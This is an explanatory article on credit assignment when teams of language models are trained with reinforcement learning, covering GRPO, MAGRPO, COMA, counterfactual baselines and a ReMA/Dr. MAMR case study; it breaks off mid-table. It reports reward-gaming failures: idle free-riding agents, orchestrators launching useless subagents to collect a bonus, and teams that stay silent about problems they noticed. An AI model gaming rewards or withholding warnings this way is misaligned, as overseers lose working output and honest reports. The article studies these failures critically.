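# Team rewards, role rewards and counterfactual credit in training groups of language models

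## How groups of language models are trained together, and how organisations fail

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Reinforcement learning improves the model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make text like its high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers first trained single models this way, and now also train teams in which one model plans, others do the work and others check it. The field is young. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys the work up to May 2026, nearly all of which falls within an eighteen-month window.

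When a team of language models gets the final answer right, the designer has to decide which members should get the credit. The designer can give every member the team's score, score each member's own output, or try to estimate what each member contributed. Human organisations face the same choice, and getting it wrong leads to familiar problems, such as staff who let their colleagues do the work and departments that don't report bad news.

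### One training step

A team might consist of an orchestrator, which divides the task, and two subagents, which carry out the parts. The training program draws a task from a dataset, such as a question that needs several web searches and whose answer the designer already has. The orchestrator receives the question and a prompt describing its role, then writes one message to each subagent. Each subagent often sees only that message and its own role prompt. It searches and writes back a summary. The orchestrator reads both summaries and writes a final answer.

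That sequence, from question to answer, is one rollout. A verifier, here a program that compares the answer with the key, returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The team attempts the same question several times, and the attempts differ because each model picks its words partly at random. In the update, the algorithm makes the text of the better attempts more probable and the text of the worse ones less probable. The cycle then repeats with another question, often thousands of times.

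The terms "pay" and "incentives" are shorthand when applied to such a team. A reward affects a member only by changing its weights, and therefore which outputs it is likely to produce. Members don't have to see their scores for this to happen, so training can lead a member to do nothing even if it has no wish to avoid work.

The members of a group can also be one model playing several roles. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of systems that search and write reports, describes a method called MHGPO that trains a team of three roles. One rewrites the search query, one ranks the documents found, and one answers. All three use the same weights and differ only in their prompt and context. MHGPO passes the score for the final answer back to all three. Because the weights are shared, an update based on the query rewriter's text also changes the model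 that writes the answers. Other designers give each role its own weights.

### Reward, advantage and GRPO

The reward is the score that the verifier returns. It is a poor guide on its own to what to reinforce, because a score of 1 means much less on a question the team always gets right than on one it nearly always fails. Algorithms therefore subtract a comparison level, the baseline, from the reward to get the advantage. Training makes the actions in a rollout more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Many older methods get the baseline from a critic, a second network that learns to predict the score.

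Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, does without the critic. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in 2024 with its DeepSeekMath model. The algorithm samples a group of attempts at one prompt and compares each with the group's own average. *Part I* (2025), a study of training techniques for reasoning models, gives the formula, which in short form is:

A = (R − mean) / std

R is the reward of one attempt, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. Suppose a team makes four attempts at a question and only one succeeds, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If two attempts had succeeded, the advantages would have been +1 and −1. If all four succeed, every advantage is zero and the team learns nothing from the question.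 The exact numbers depend on how the software computes the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. Dividing by G − 1 instead of G, where G is the size of the group, would give +1.5 and −0.5 in the one-success case.

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. Zhang (2026), in the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*, calls this a crude approximation that works on shorter attempts. The approximation gets worse on long ones. Agents in one software-engineering set-up averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. When such an attempt fails, dozens of correct steps can receive the same penalty as the early mistake that preceded them. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which step, or which member of the group, caused the result.

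GRPO compares attempts at the same prompt, but *Stronger-MAS* points out that prompts in a team differ by role and by turn. Four attempts by a subagent may start from four different messages from the orchestrator. Comparing each attempt with their average then measures the quality of the instructions the subagent received as well as the quality of its work.

### MAGRPO: one score for everyone

The plain way around all this is to compute one advantage for the whole team and use it for every member. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, do so with an algorithm they call MAGRPO, for multi-agent GRPO, which they first released in August 2025. Every member writes a group of responses to the same task. The algorithm joins the members' responses into complete team attempts, and a reward function scores each attempt once. If the work runs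 over several turns, R at a given turn is the sum of the scores from that turn to the end. The advantage is then simply:

A = R − mean

MAGRPO drops the division by the standard deviation. In the four-rollout example, the successful attempt gets +0.75 and the others get −0.25, and every member receives the same value for a given attempt. Each member has its own weights, which the algorithm updates using that member's text. After training, the members work without a central controller.

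Liu and colleagues defend the common score against rewards tailored to each role. They argue that role-specific rewards need careful design by hand, rest on a rationale that is seldom well justified, and can set members against each other, whereas a common score leaves members free to specialise. Another, more practical reason is that their method, MAGRPO, avoids a centralised critic. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026), which adapts MAGRPO to its own setting, describes such a critic as compute-intensive and unstable at the scale of language models.

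In the main test, two small coding models, each with 3 billion parameters, wrote Python programs together. One wrote a helper function and the other the main function, and neither saw the other's part. The reward had levels for including both functions, valid syntax and the share of unit tests passed, plus a bonus when the main function used the helper properly. On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 problems, an untrained pair working in parallel passed 42.5% of tests and a trained pair passed 61.6%. A single untrained model with 7 billion parameters did slightly better than the trained pair, at 64.8%. Liu and colleagues then assembled a second set from problems that divide naturally into two functions. On this set the trained pair passed 71.2%, while the single model passed 63.4% untrained and 66.7% trained. A second turn with error messages raised the pair's scores to 68.4% on HumanEval and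 75.0% on the new set. So two models can learn from a shared score to fit their work together without exchanging messages, at least where the work splits cleanly.

Their writing experiment is weaker evidence because the reward did not measure whether the summaries were accurate. Two models summarised a Reddit post, one briefly and one at length. The trained pair reached 94.5% of the possible reward, while a larger single model reached 36.7%. The reward measured the lengths of the two summaries, the overlap in their vocabulary and the number of transition words, but did not compare either summary with the post.

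MAGRPO also seems to suit short tasks better than long ones. In *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024, since updated), Christopher Amato, one of MAGRPO's developers, reports a comparison with two methods that, unlike MAGRPO, use critics. All three performed about equally on short tasks with frequent rewards, but the method whose critic saw the whole team's history did considerably better on long tasks with rare rewards.

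### Three families of reward

Zhang's survey of team training sorts rewards into eight families by what they measure and where the signal comes from. Three broader categories are enough to discuss who gets credit.

A team reward is a single score for the group's final result, given unchanged to every member. MAGRPO is a typical example. The designer only needs a way to check the final result, and the reward gives no member a reason to work against the team. However, the score doesn't show what each member contributed, and the longer the rollout, the harder it is to distinguish any single decision's effect from noise.

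A role reward scores one member's own output, using a check or judge specific to that role. Unit tests might score a coder, and a second language model might rate a planner's plan. This ties the reward more directly to each member's work than a team reward does, but the designer has to write a separate standard for every role, and the models can learn to exploit each one.

Counterfactual credit compares the team's result with the result had the member been absent or acted differently:

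credit = R(what happened) − R(member absent or acting differently)

Counterfactual credit is older than language models. A method called COMA compares the team's result with the average result the team would get over one member's other possible actions. The Shapley value, from game theory, measures something different: it averages a member's contribution over every possible subset of the team. Zhang's survey of credit assignment stresses that changing the reference action, or how the rest of the team behaves afterwards, changes the quantity being measured, and that a clean comparison has to restart the task from exactly the same state. The comparison also takes extra work, because someone has to run or estimate the alternative.

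Many designers mix types of reward by adding one or two weighted bonuses to the team's score. They set the weights by hand in every mixed system that Zhang reviewed.

### How organisations fail, and how to tell

A bureaucratic failure occurs when a group's division of labour defeats the group's purpose. Six kinds matter for trained teams, and each leaves signs in the rollouts or the scores.

An idle agent, also called a lazy agent or a free-rider, contributes almost nothing but still shares in the team's reward. Zhang names free-riding as a main risk of team rewards, and the reasoning agent in ReMA, a two-agent system, came to free-ride. Researchers can detect an idle agent by blanking out its messages and running the team again. If the score doesn't drop, the agent was idle. The amount an agent writes is a less reliable sign, since it can produce pages that no other agent uses.

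Credit for faulty work is harder to spot because the final score looks fine. If a subagent returns a false summary but the orchestrator still reaches the right answer, a team reward makes similar false summaries more likely. Training also discourages careful work when it is part of a failed rollout. Someone has to check the intermediate outputs separately and count how many faulty ones received a positive advantage.

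Goal displacement is the pursuit of a measured sub-goal in place of the purpose it was meant to serve. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Lost Purposes* (2007) gives the classic example of a Soviet shoe factory that beat its quota by making lots of tiny shoes. He explains that organisations can only reward today what they can measure today, which tends to be an intermediate step. Trained teams do this too. Zhang describes orchestrators that collect a bonus for parallel work by launching subagents that do nothing useful. The reward for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, includes a term to discourage this. In a mild case from the MAGRPO experiments, the models cooperated in form only. On HumanEval problems too simple to split, they tended to write a main function that merely wrapped the helper. Goal displacement can be recognised when the sub-goal score rises while the final result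 stays flat or falls.

In other teams, coordination takes time away from the work. Liu and colleagues measured this on untrained pairs of coding models. Pairs working in parallel took 1.1 seconds per HumanEval problem and passed 42.5% of tests. When the two models read each other's drafts and revised, they took 2.8 seconds and passed 41.2%. Communication helped when one model read the other's finished function before writing its own, and those pairs took 2.2 seconds and passed 56.4%. Training can increase the waste if a judge scores the messages, because models learn to pad them. An observer can detect this waste by comparing the tokens and time used for messages with the change in the final score.

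A team can also notice a problem, such as a harmful request or corrupt data, and not tell the user, the operator or anyone else who could act. This can happen even when the team refuses the request or works around the problem. Superiors will not correct this if they also benefit from silence. Yudkowsky writes that in the Soviet case, the higher bureaucrats did not look hard because they also wanted to report full quotas. A reward based only on the final answer gives no credit for a warning. A useful measure is how often members report, to someone outside the team, the problems that the transcript shows they recognised.

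Role conflict occurs when one member's reward rises through an action that lowers the team's result or another member's reward. For example, a tester that earns a point for every program it rejects gains by rejecting correct ones. Role conflict shows up in a plot of each role's reward and the team's result when one curve rises as another falls. Roles can also agree too closely. Zhang warns that when a checker and the model it checks come from the same family, the two can drift together until the checker's score is meaningless.

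### Trees of delegated questions

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, were worrying about bureaucracies before anyone trained language models in teams. In January 2016, one of them, Paul Christiano, proposed a thought experiment in which a man named Hugh has a machine that answers any question as Hugh would if he had the machine himself. Each imagined Hugh can therefore ask further Hughs sub-questions, which creates a tree of delegated questions. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". He thought it was the best way then available to specify a person's enlightened judgment, but acknowledged that it had many problems.

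He also proposed a way to approach the ideal in practice. As Stuart Armstrong summarises it in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a human works with many copies of a simple AI agent, developers train a faster agent to reproduce what the group does, and the human repeats the process with copies of the new agent.

A deep tree of delegation resembles a bureaucracy and may lose its purpose in the same way. Yudkowsky argues that in organisations, every link between an action and its consequence loses some information and some incentive. Armstrong makes a similar point about subagents. A subagent driving a virtuous person to an important meeting cannot judge whether it may run over a pigeon unless it knows how much the meeting matters and whether the pigeon is the last of its kind. Giving every subagent the full context would solve this problem but defeat the point of dividing the work.

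Defenders of HCH reply that human bureaucracies fail largely because their members want different things, a problem that copies of one well-meaning person would not have. Critics answer that organisations of well-meaning people fail too, and they attribute this more to problems of information than to motives. They argue that it is hard to tell who has done good work without knowing the subject, and that a persuasive message can be passed up the tree whether or not it is true.

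Joint training is one way to test whether groups fail because their members are selfish. Under a pure team reward, members formally have no competing interests because they all receive the same score. If some members still become idle, or training still reinforces faulty work, selfishness cannot be the reason.

The comparison between HCH and trained teams is only partial, because the members of HCH imitate a human and are not optimised for a score. Some failures of trained teams may therefore come from optimisation and have no counterpart in HCH. Christiano also sketched a variant, max-HCH, in which a reinforcement learner maximises a human's evaluation of its output. This is closer to joint training, but the judge is a person who can consult the tree, whereas a trained team is often scored only against an answer key or unit tests, which don't exist for the questions HCH was meant to answer.

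## One two-agent team scored in three ways: a worked example

A small team with invented numbers can show how team rewards, role rewards and counterfactual credit differ. A Thinker reads a question and sends a plan to a Solver, which writes the answer. A verifier scores the answer 1 or 0. The Thinker writes either a short plan or a detailed one. The team succeeds 80% of the time after a short plan but only 40% of the time after a detailed one, perhaps because the detailed plan leads the Solver into mistakes it would not have made alone. Without a plan, the Solver succeeds 70% of the time. At the start of training the two kinds of plan are equally common, so the team's average is 60%.

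Short plans help this team and detailed plans hurt it, so training should make short plans more common. The table shows the Thinker's signal under each reward, averaged over many attempts.

| Signal for the Thinker | Short plan | Detailed plan |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Team reward minus the team's average (0.6) | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Team reward minus the Solver's score alone (0.7) | +0.1 | −0.3 |
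| Role reward: a judge's score for detail | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Role reward minus its average (0.7) | −0.2 | +0.2 |

Removing the Thinker lets the designer measure how plans affect the Solver, which the team's average does not show. Compared with the Solver working alone, a short plan raises the success rate by ten percentage points and a detailed plan lowers it by thirty. The judge in the last two rows, a second language model that grades plans, gives detailed plans higher scores than short ones, so training on its scores makes the harmful plans more common.

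### Why the baseline cancels

The removal signal punishes detailed plans more than it rewards short ones, which makes it look as if it would teach the Thinker something different from the team reward. On average it doesn't. Let p be the probability of a short plan, and let a single weight θ control it through p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). Policy gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, multiply each attempt's advantage by the slope of the log-probability of what the agent did. That slope is 1 − p for a short plan and −p for a detailed one. With any baseline b, the average update to θ is:

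p(1 − p)(0.8 − b) − (1 − p)p(0.4 − b) = p(1 − p)(0.8 − 0.4)

The baseline b cancels out of the average update, which at p = 0.5 is +0.1 whether b is zero, the team's average or the Solver's solo score. The judge's scores give an average update of p(1 − p)(0.5 − 0.9), or −0.1, which is the same size but in the wrong direction.

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, prove the general case, for any number of agents and actions. Write π(a) for the probability that an agent takes action a, and ∇ for the slope with respect to its weights. The baseline's average contribution is:

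Σ π(a) · ∇log π(a) · b = b · ∇Σ π(a) = b · ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of an agent's actions always add up to 1, so training can only raise some by lowering others, and the changes add up to zero. A baseline that is the same for every action multiplies all these changes by the same number, so its contributions also add up to zero. The baseline can still vary with the question or with what other agents did beforehand.

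Even if every plan gets negative credit, the Thinker cannot learn to send nothing unless it sometimes sends an empty message. If short plans succeeded 60% of the time instead of 80%, the removal credit would be −0.1 for a short plan and −0.3 for a detailed one, and training would still make short plans more common.

The baseline does change the noise. Each attempt scores 1 or 0, so single updates scatter widely around their average of +0.1. At p = 0.5 their variance is 0.14 with no baseline, 0.05 with the team's average and 0.0525 with the Solver's exact solo rate. But the exact solo rate is unknown during training. Estimating it from one solo attempt per plan requires an extra Solver run and gives a variance of 0.105, about twice the variance with the team's average. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, use the same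 baseline theorem to justify removing a Thinker, and claim less noise only where the solo score is a good enough baseline.

Counterfactual credit of this kind therefore also leaves out whatever the team reward omits. Suppose some short plans contain a warning that the data in the question look corrupt. If the warning does not affect the answer, the removal credit is +0.1 with or without it, and training does not tend to preserve it. If the warning distracts the Solver and success falls to 75%, training makes warnings rarer, at the same average pace under either baseline. Someone who wants the warnings has to add them to the reward.

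A role reward can do this because it changes the objective, which is also why it can do harm. Suppose the Thinker receives the team's score plus w times the judge's score. Short plans then earn more as long as w is below 1. If detailed plans succeeded 75% of the time instead of 40%, they would earn more at any w above 0.125. A small bonus can therefore change which plan earns more when the plans' success rates are close.

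### Where the cancellation fails

The baseline must not depend on what the agent does, but a careless counterfactual can make it do so. Suppose the Solver's "solo" run can still use notes it made while reading the plan. Notes from a short plan do no harm, but notes from a detailed plan cut the solo success rate to 20%. The credit for a detailed plan is then 0.4 − 0.2 = +0.2, compared with +0.1 for a short plan. Training therefore favours the detailed plan because it lowers the baseline.

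People can exploit comparisons too. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), the economist Bengt Holmström warns that comparing agents who work together can harm cooperation or lead to collusion. He explains that comparisons are useful when another agent's results reveal something about outside conditions that affected both. In training, a teammate's score could serve as a baseline for the same reason, but only if the agent cannot influence that score. Otherwise it can gain by making the teammate do worse.

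GRPO's baseline breaks the rule slightly, since the group average includes the attempt being compared. This is harmless because subtracting the average of all G attempts is the same as subtracting the average of the others and multiplying the result by (G − 1)/G. With four attempts, every update shrinks by a quarter and keeps its direction.

Dividing by the standard deviation can do more damage. It rescales both plans equally within a question, but it changes how much each question counts relative to the others. Suppose half the questions behave as above, and on the other half short plans succeed 65% of the time and detailed plans always succeed. Short plans are better overall, because they lead by 40 points on one half and trail by 35 on the other. In large groups the standard deviations are about 0.49 and 0.38. After division the lead becomes 0.82 and the deficit 0.92, so a Thinker that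 writes the same kind of plan for every question learns to write detailed ones.

Clipping can also make the cancellation inexact. GRPO limits how far a batch of attempts can shift the probability of any output, and an output that reaches the limit stops contributing to the update. The limit applies in the direction of the advantage, whose sign depends partly on the baseline, so two baselines can exclude different outputs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that clipping only approximates the cautious updates assumed in their argument for steady improvement. One-sided filters, which keep positive advantages and discard negative ones, distort the average more directly because they credit a risky plan for its successes without penalizing its failures.

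### Wolpert and Tumer's condition

Around 2000, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer of NASA's Ames Research Center studied how to set goals for large groups of learning agents. They used "world utility" for the designer's goal and "private utility" for the score that each agent learns from. Their central condition is that, with everyone else's actions fixed, an agent's private utility ranks its actions in the same order as the world utility does. They called a system that meets this condition "factored". *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) states the same condition for teams of language models, with the team reward as the world utility. The scores from the judge who likes detail don't meet this condition.

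Rewarding agents on an accurate measure of their own work can still leave the group worse off. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) describes six drivers who split evenly between two highways, each with a cost of 83 units in tolls or delays. A new road then connects the highways. Each driver takes the route with the lowest cost to themselves, and the cost rises to 92 for all six. The drivers judge their own costs correctly, but their scores leave out the delay they impose on each other. In simulated data networks, routers that minimised the cost of their own traffic produced costs as much as 32% higher than routers with goals designed to match the goal for the whole network.

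A team reward is always factored, because each agent's private utility is the world utility. Its weakness is noise, and Tumer and Wolpert point out in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* that the noise gets worse as the group grows. They recommend subtracting a quantity that depends only on the other agents' actions, which doesn't change how each agent's own actions rank.

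One version, the wonderful life utility, subtracts the score the group would have had if the agent had taken a fixed default action. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* compares it to the change in the world's utility if the agent "had never existed". Removing the Thinker is a case of this, with no plan as the default. The other version is the aristocrat utility, which subtracts the average over the actions the agent might have taken:

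aristocrat utility = R(what happened) − average R over the agent's own possible actions

The average weights each action by how often the agent takes it, with the other agents' actions held fixed. For the Thinker, this gives +0.2 and −0.2, the same as subtracting the team's average, because no other agent acts before it.

The team-average baseline and the aristocrat utility give different scores once a teammate's work varies. Suppose a Researcher first supplies notes, which are good three times out of four. After good notes, a short plan succeeds 90% of the time and a detailed one 50%. After bad notes, the rates are 50% and 10%. The overall rates are still 80% and 40%, and the team's average is still 60%. Measured against that average, a short plan after bad notes gets −0.1, although it was the better choice. Under the aristocrat utility, it is measured against the 30% average for plans that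 follow bad notes and gets +0.2. Every short plan gets +0.2 and every detailed plan −0.2 under this utility, whether the notes were good or bad.

Tumer and Wolpert tested these utilities on a problem with 100 faulty measuring devices. Each device had an agent that decided whether to include it, and the group tried to bring the average error of the included devices close to zero. Agents with the aristocrat utility did best, followed by a simple search that kept any improvement it found, and agents that learned from the common score did worst. With 1,000 devices, the aristocrat agents beat the search by up to a factor of twenty. Each agent had only two possible actions, so the result is good evidence about noise in large groups but little evidence about whether anyone can compute such averages for written messages.

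Language models in a team often act in sequence, which complicates the definition. The Solver writes its answer after reading the Thinker's plan. If the comparison held that answer fixed, changing the plan could not change the score, and every plan would get zero credit. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore let the baseline depend only on messages before the agent's own, and have later agents write a new response to each alternative.

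### COMA: learning the comparison

Calculating these utilities directly means replaying the task, and the wonderful life version also needs a sensible default action. COMA, which Foerster and colleagues introduced in their 2017 paper, avoids both by training a critic to estimate the team's future reward Q for any combination of actions. Each agent's advantage is:

A = Q(all actions as taken) − Σ π(a′) · Q(agent's action changed to a′, others as taken)

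This has the form of the aristocrat utility, with estimates in place of replays. Earlier researchers had mostly avoided that utility when agents learned the value of each action directly, because it depends on the agent's current policy. As the agent learns, its policy changes, and so do the values it is trying to learn. COMA uses the average over the agent's actions only as a baseline, whose expected effect on the update is zero.

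Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, with one controller per unit. Every controller received the same reward, based mainly on damage inflicted and suffered. They compared COMA with a version that also had a central critic but used one baseline per situation for all units, instead of a separate one for each. COMA won 81% of battles between teams of five marines, and the other version won 71%. In the hardest scenario, with two types of unit, the figures were 47% and 39%. Neither baseline should change the average update, so the gain probably comes from less noise and differences in how well the critics learned.

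COMA's critic estimates a value for each action available to a unit, such as moving in a direction or attacking a particular enemy. But a Thinker chooses among all the plans it could write, which are too many for any network to list a value for each.

### Free-riding and the cost of effort

Economists have their own explanation of idle team members. Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) considers a group in which no one can observe anyone else's effort, only the total output. Each member's welfare is pay minus a private cost of effort. Pay depends only on output, and the members' shares must add up to exactly what the team produces. Under these assumptions, no sharing rule can make the efficient level of effort stable, because at least one member will always gain by doing less. Border (2004) gives the full proof in notes also titled *Moral hazard in teams*.

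In an invented example, two partners each add one unit of output per unit of effort, and an effort of a costs a partner a²/2. Their joint surplus is largest when both choose an effort of 1. If they split the output equally, each bears the full cost of extra effort but keeps only half of what it produces, so both choose 0.5 and the surplus falls from 1 to 0.75. For both to choose 1, each would have to receive the whole of every extra unit of joint output, which is impossible because they are dividing the same output.

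The solution is to pay the members less than the team produces. Each partner could receive 0.9 if output reaches 2, and nothing if it falls short. A partner who slacks then saves at most 0.5 in effort but loses 0.9 in pay. Someone outside the team has to keep the forfeited output, and Holmström argued that this gives firms with partly separate owners an advantage over partnerships. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, replied that this solution does not generally work when members dislike risk. He proposed a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member after a poor result and can sometimes restore efficient effort without withholding output from the team.

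Two assumptions behind Holmström's result don't hold for trained language models. First, the members don't have to divide the team reward, because the training program can give each of them the full amount. Each member's score then reflects the whole of any improvement, as efficiency requires. Second, effort doesn't by itself make a member worse off. Writing a plan uses computing time, which costs the operator money, but it lowers the Thinker's reward only if the designer makes it do so.

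A length penalty does that. Suppose the penalty for a short plan from the Thinker is 0.15. Sending the plan scores 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65, while an empty message scores 0.7, so training favours silence. Any penalty above 0.10, the plan's contribution to success, has this effect. Whether that is free-riding depends on who does the extra work. If the Solver needs a longer answer without the plan, and the extra length adds a penalty of 0.10, the team's total is 0.65 with the plan and 0.60 without it. A Thinker penalised only for its own words learns to leave the work to the Solver, although the team does better with the plan. Penalising every member for the team's total length would remove this conflict. A penalty for drifting from the original model, which some training programs include, differs because it discourages any new habit, whether that means more work or less.

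Without such a penalty, a member may still become idle because of noise or early incompetence. If its messages matter little compared with everything else that affects the score, a finite number of attempts may not reveal their value. To see the effect of early incompetence, suppose the Thinker starts with detailed plans 49% of the time, empty messages 49% and short plans only 2%. The average score is 0.555, so an empty message has an advantage of +0.145 and a short plan +0.245. But short plans are so rare that the total push towards empty messages is about fourteen times as strong as the push towards short plans. The Thinker first learns to send empty messages, and afterwards it seldom writes the short plans that would show its value. This happens even though the reward is accurate and every member shares in it fully. Subtracting the Solver's solo score would not change this on average,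 because it is only another baseline. The designer would have to make short plans more common in the attempts, for example by prompting for them.

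## ReMA and Dr. MAMR: a reasoning agent that stops contributing

One well-documented case of an agent that stops contributing comes from *ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025), which trains two agents to solve maths problems together. A meta-thinking agent plans and checks progress, and a reasoning agent carries out the plan and writes the answer. Wan, Li and colleagues expected two specialists to learn these skills more efficiently than one model learning both at once.

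ReMA has two versions. In the single-turn version, the meta-thinking agent writes one plan, the reasoning agent writes one solution, and each has its own weights. In the multi-turn version, the agents take turns, share the same weights and differ only in their prompts. The meta-thinking agent decides when to stop by writing a tag that declares the work finished, and the reasoning agent then gives the final answer. The exchange receives a reward of 1 if that answer is correct and the tag is present. This is a team reward, because every turn by either agent receives the same advantage.

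The multi-turn version's accuracy rose from about 55% to 70% during training, and it gained about 5% on average across seven test sets. But the results depended heavily on the limits for turn length and number of turns. Under some limits the model filled a turn with repetitions, and under others it produced empty responses after a few turns. Wan and colleagues linked both failures to the difficulty of assigning credit over long exchanges.

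### What the idle agent writes

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) examined the two agents' outputs in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* and found that the reasoning agent often left its turn blank, summarised what the meta-thinking agent had written, or copied it. In one exchange, the agents were asked how many ways the letters of ELLIPSE can be arranged. The meta-thinking agent noticed the repeated L but missed the repeated E, so it calculated 2,520 instead of 1,260. The reasoning agent wrote nothing. The meta-thinking agent then declared the work finished, and the reasoning agent gave 2,520 as the answer.

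Zhang and colleagues measured idleness using attention, the mechanism through which a language model draws on earlier text when it chooses the next token. They blocked all attention to one agent's message and compared the model's predictions for the next message with and without the block. The difference between the predictions is the message's influence. A blank message has almost no influence, and a copy has little because the original is still visible. The measure can miss useful work, however, because an agent that checks a correct plan and confirms it may also have little influence.

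By this measure, both agents contributed substantially before training. During ReMA training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly, then fell towards zero, while the meta-thinking agent's grew. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the untrained pair scored 75.0% and the ReMA-trained pair 74.4%. Zhang and colleagues then told the reasoning agent never to leave a turn blank and the meta-thinking agent not to work out the final answer. This narrowed the gap in influence and raised the score to 75.6%. Their method, Dr. MAMR, reached 78.4%.

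The first three scores are too close to support a strong conclusion. The drop after ReMA training amounts to three problems out of 500, and the gain from the new prompts to six. The drop may also come from a different version of ReMA than the one with the idle agent. Wan and colleagues had already published the same two scores, 75.0 and 74.4, for their single-turn version. Four of the seven ReMA scores in Zhang and colleagues' main comparison for this model match the single-turn scores to two decimal places, so some figures may come from the earlier results. The transcripts and influence curves are better evidence of idleness than the accuracy scores.

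### Dividing by the number of turns

Zhang and colleagues trace the idleness to a detail of the training formula. Wan and colleagues had divided each exchange's update by its number of turns, T, so that long exchanges would not dominate training. Leaving out clipping, the update from one exchange is:

update = (1/T) · Σ (advantage × slope of the log-probability of each turn)

Suppose two exchanges start the same way and both reach the right answer with an advantage of +1, one in 2 turns and the other in 6. Each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in the short exchange and 1/6 in the long one, so training pushes three times as hard towards the message that led to the short exchange. The paper's theorem states that, in general, the shorter of two equally rewarded exchanges has the larger effect if their slopes are of similar size. The longer one has an equal effect only if its slope is larger by the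 ratio of the two lengths, which is a factor of three here.

When an exchange fails with an advantage of −1, each turn gets −1/2 if the exchange is the short one and −1/6 if it is the long one, so the short failure receives the larger penalty. Zhang and colleagues write that it receives the smaller one, which contradicts their own formula. This error makes the bias look more general than it is. If a team had only these two ways of working and both succeeded equally often, the positive and negative advantages of each would average to zero, even after dividing by 2 or 6, so training would favour neither.

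The bias does appear when both ways of working beat the team's average. Suppose a third, muddled way of working is equally common and succeeds 20% of the time, while short and long exchanges both succeed 80% of the time. The average is 60%, so short and long exchanges both have an average advantage of +0.2 before any division by the standard deviation. After division by T, the short ones get +0.10 per turn and the long ones about +0.03, so both become more common, but short exchanges do so faster. Once the muddled attempts have disappeared, neither has an average advantage, but by then the team may mostly use short exchanges. This could plausibly happen early in training, when many attempts fail.

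A preference for short exchanges doesn't by itself explain why the reasoning agent in particular falls silent, since a blank turn still counts as a turn. It probably falls silent because the quickest way to finish is for the meta-thinking agent to solve the problem in its first message and end the exchange in its second, which leaves the reasoning agent nothing to do. In the single-turn version, Wan and colleagues guarded against this with a penalty of 1 whenever the meta-thinking agent stated an answer, but the reward they describe for the multi-turn version has no such penalty.

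Zhang and colleagues also found that, over the first 20 training steps, exchanges with blanks or copies consistently had fewer turns than the others. That fits their explanation, but easy problems could produce the same pattern, because they need fewer turns and leave less for a second agent to add.

The formula also divides each turn's update by the number of tokens in that turn, which may matter. Dr. MAMR keeps this division. A blank reply is little more than an end marker, so one token gets the weight that a full reply spreads over hundreds. When the exchange succeeds, this strongly reinforces ending the message immediately.

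### Is the shared reward to blame?

A shared reward may not be enough by itself to cause free-riding, although that is the more common explanation and the one in Zhang's survey of team training. Holmström's version of it assumes that effort makes an agent worse off, and the multi-turn reward doesn't penalize the reasoning agent for writing.

In another of Wan and colleagues' experiments, contributing did put the planner's reward at risk. The planner could break a problem into parts, rewrite it or pass it on unchanged, and badly formatted output lowered its reward. A planner with 1 billion parameters soon passed every problem on unchanged, because it wasn't good at the other two options and they were harder to format correctly. A planner with 8 billion parameters learned to vary its choice with the difficulty of the problem.

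The shared reward does contribute to the reasoning agent's idleness in ReMA. Once the meta-thinking agent solves most problems alone, the score hardly depends on what the reasoning agent writes, so the reward does little to get that agent working again. The division by turns is a plausible reason the agent becomes idle, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it in isolation, which would require running ReMA with only the division removed.

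### Paying for influence and for restarts

To repair ReMA, Dr. MAMR drops the division by the number of turns and adds a bonus for influence and a reward for restarting at the right moment.

Measuring influence during training is harder than measuring it afterwards, because each message has only one continuation and its apparent influence may depend on its exact wording. Zhang and colleagues therefore group messages that mean nearly the same thing, using a small language model to judge similarity. For each message in a group, they compare the probability of the next message with and without it in the history, then average over the group. They call the result Shapley-inspired, but it doesn't average over subsets of the team as the Shapley value does. The printed formula also subtracts in the wrong order, presumably because of a slip in the write-up, so it gives the lowest scores to the messages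 that most raised the probability of what followed.

The restart reward is meant to help the reasoning agent recover from early mistakes, which it can get stuck on as the agents talk more. Dr. MAMR lets the reasoning agent write a marker that discards its earlier work and begins again. To score a restart, the training program hides the agent's earlier messages and checks whether the final answer becomes more or less probable. If the answer is right, the restart earns +1 when the answer becomes more probable and −1 when it becomes less probable. The signs are reversed for a wrong answer. The published example of a restart is unconvincing, because the reasoning agent discards four correct intersection points and then lists the same four again.

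The training signal for each turn combines the three parts:

advantage = outcome + 0.1 × influence + 0.1 × restart

All three are standardised first. Zhang and colleagues kept both weights at 0.1 throughout to limit computation. They then left out one repair at a time and tested the 7-billion-parameter model on four sets of maths problems. The averages in the table cover only these four sets.

| System | AIME24 | AMC23 | Gaokao | Olympiad | Average |
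|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model trained with GRPO | 16.7 | 55.0 | 64.6 | 48.6 | 46.2 |
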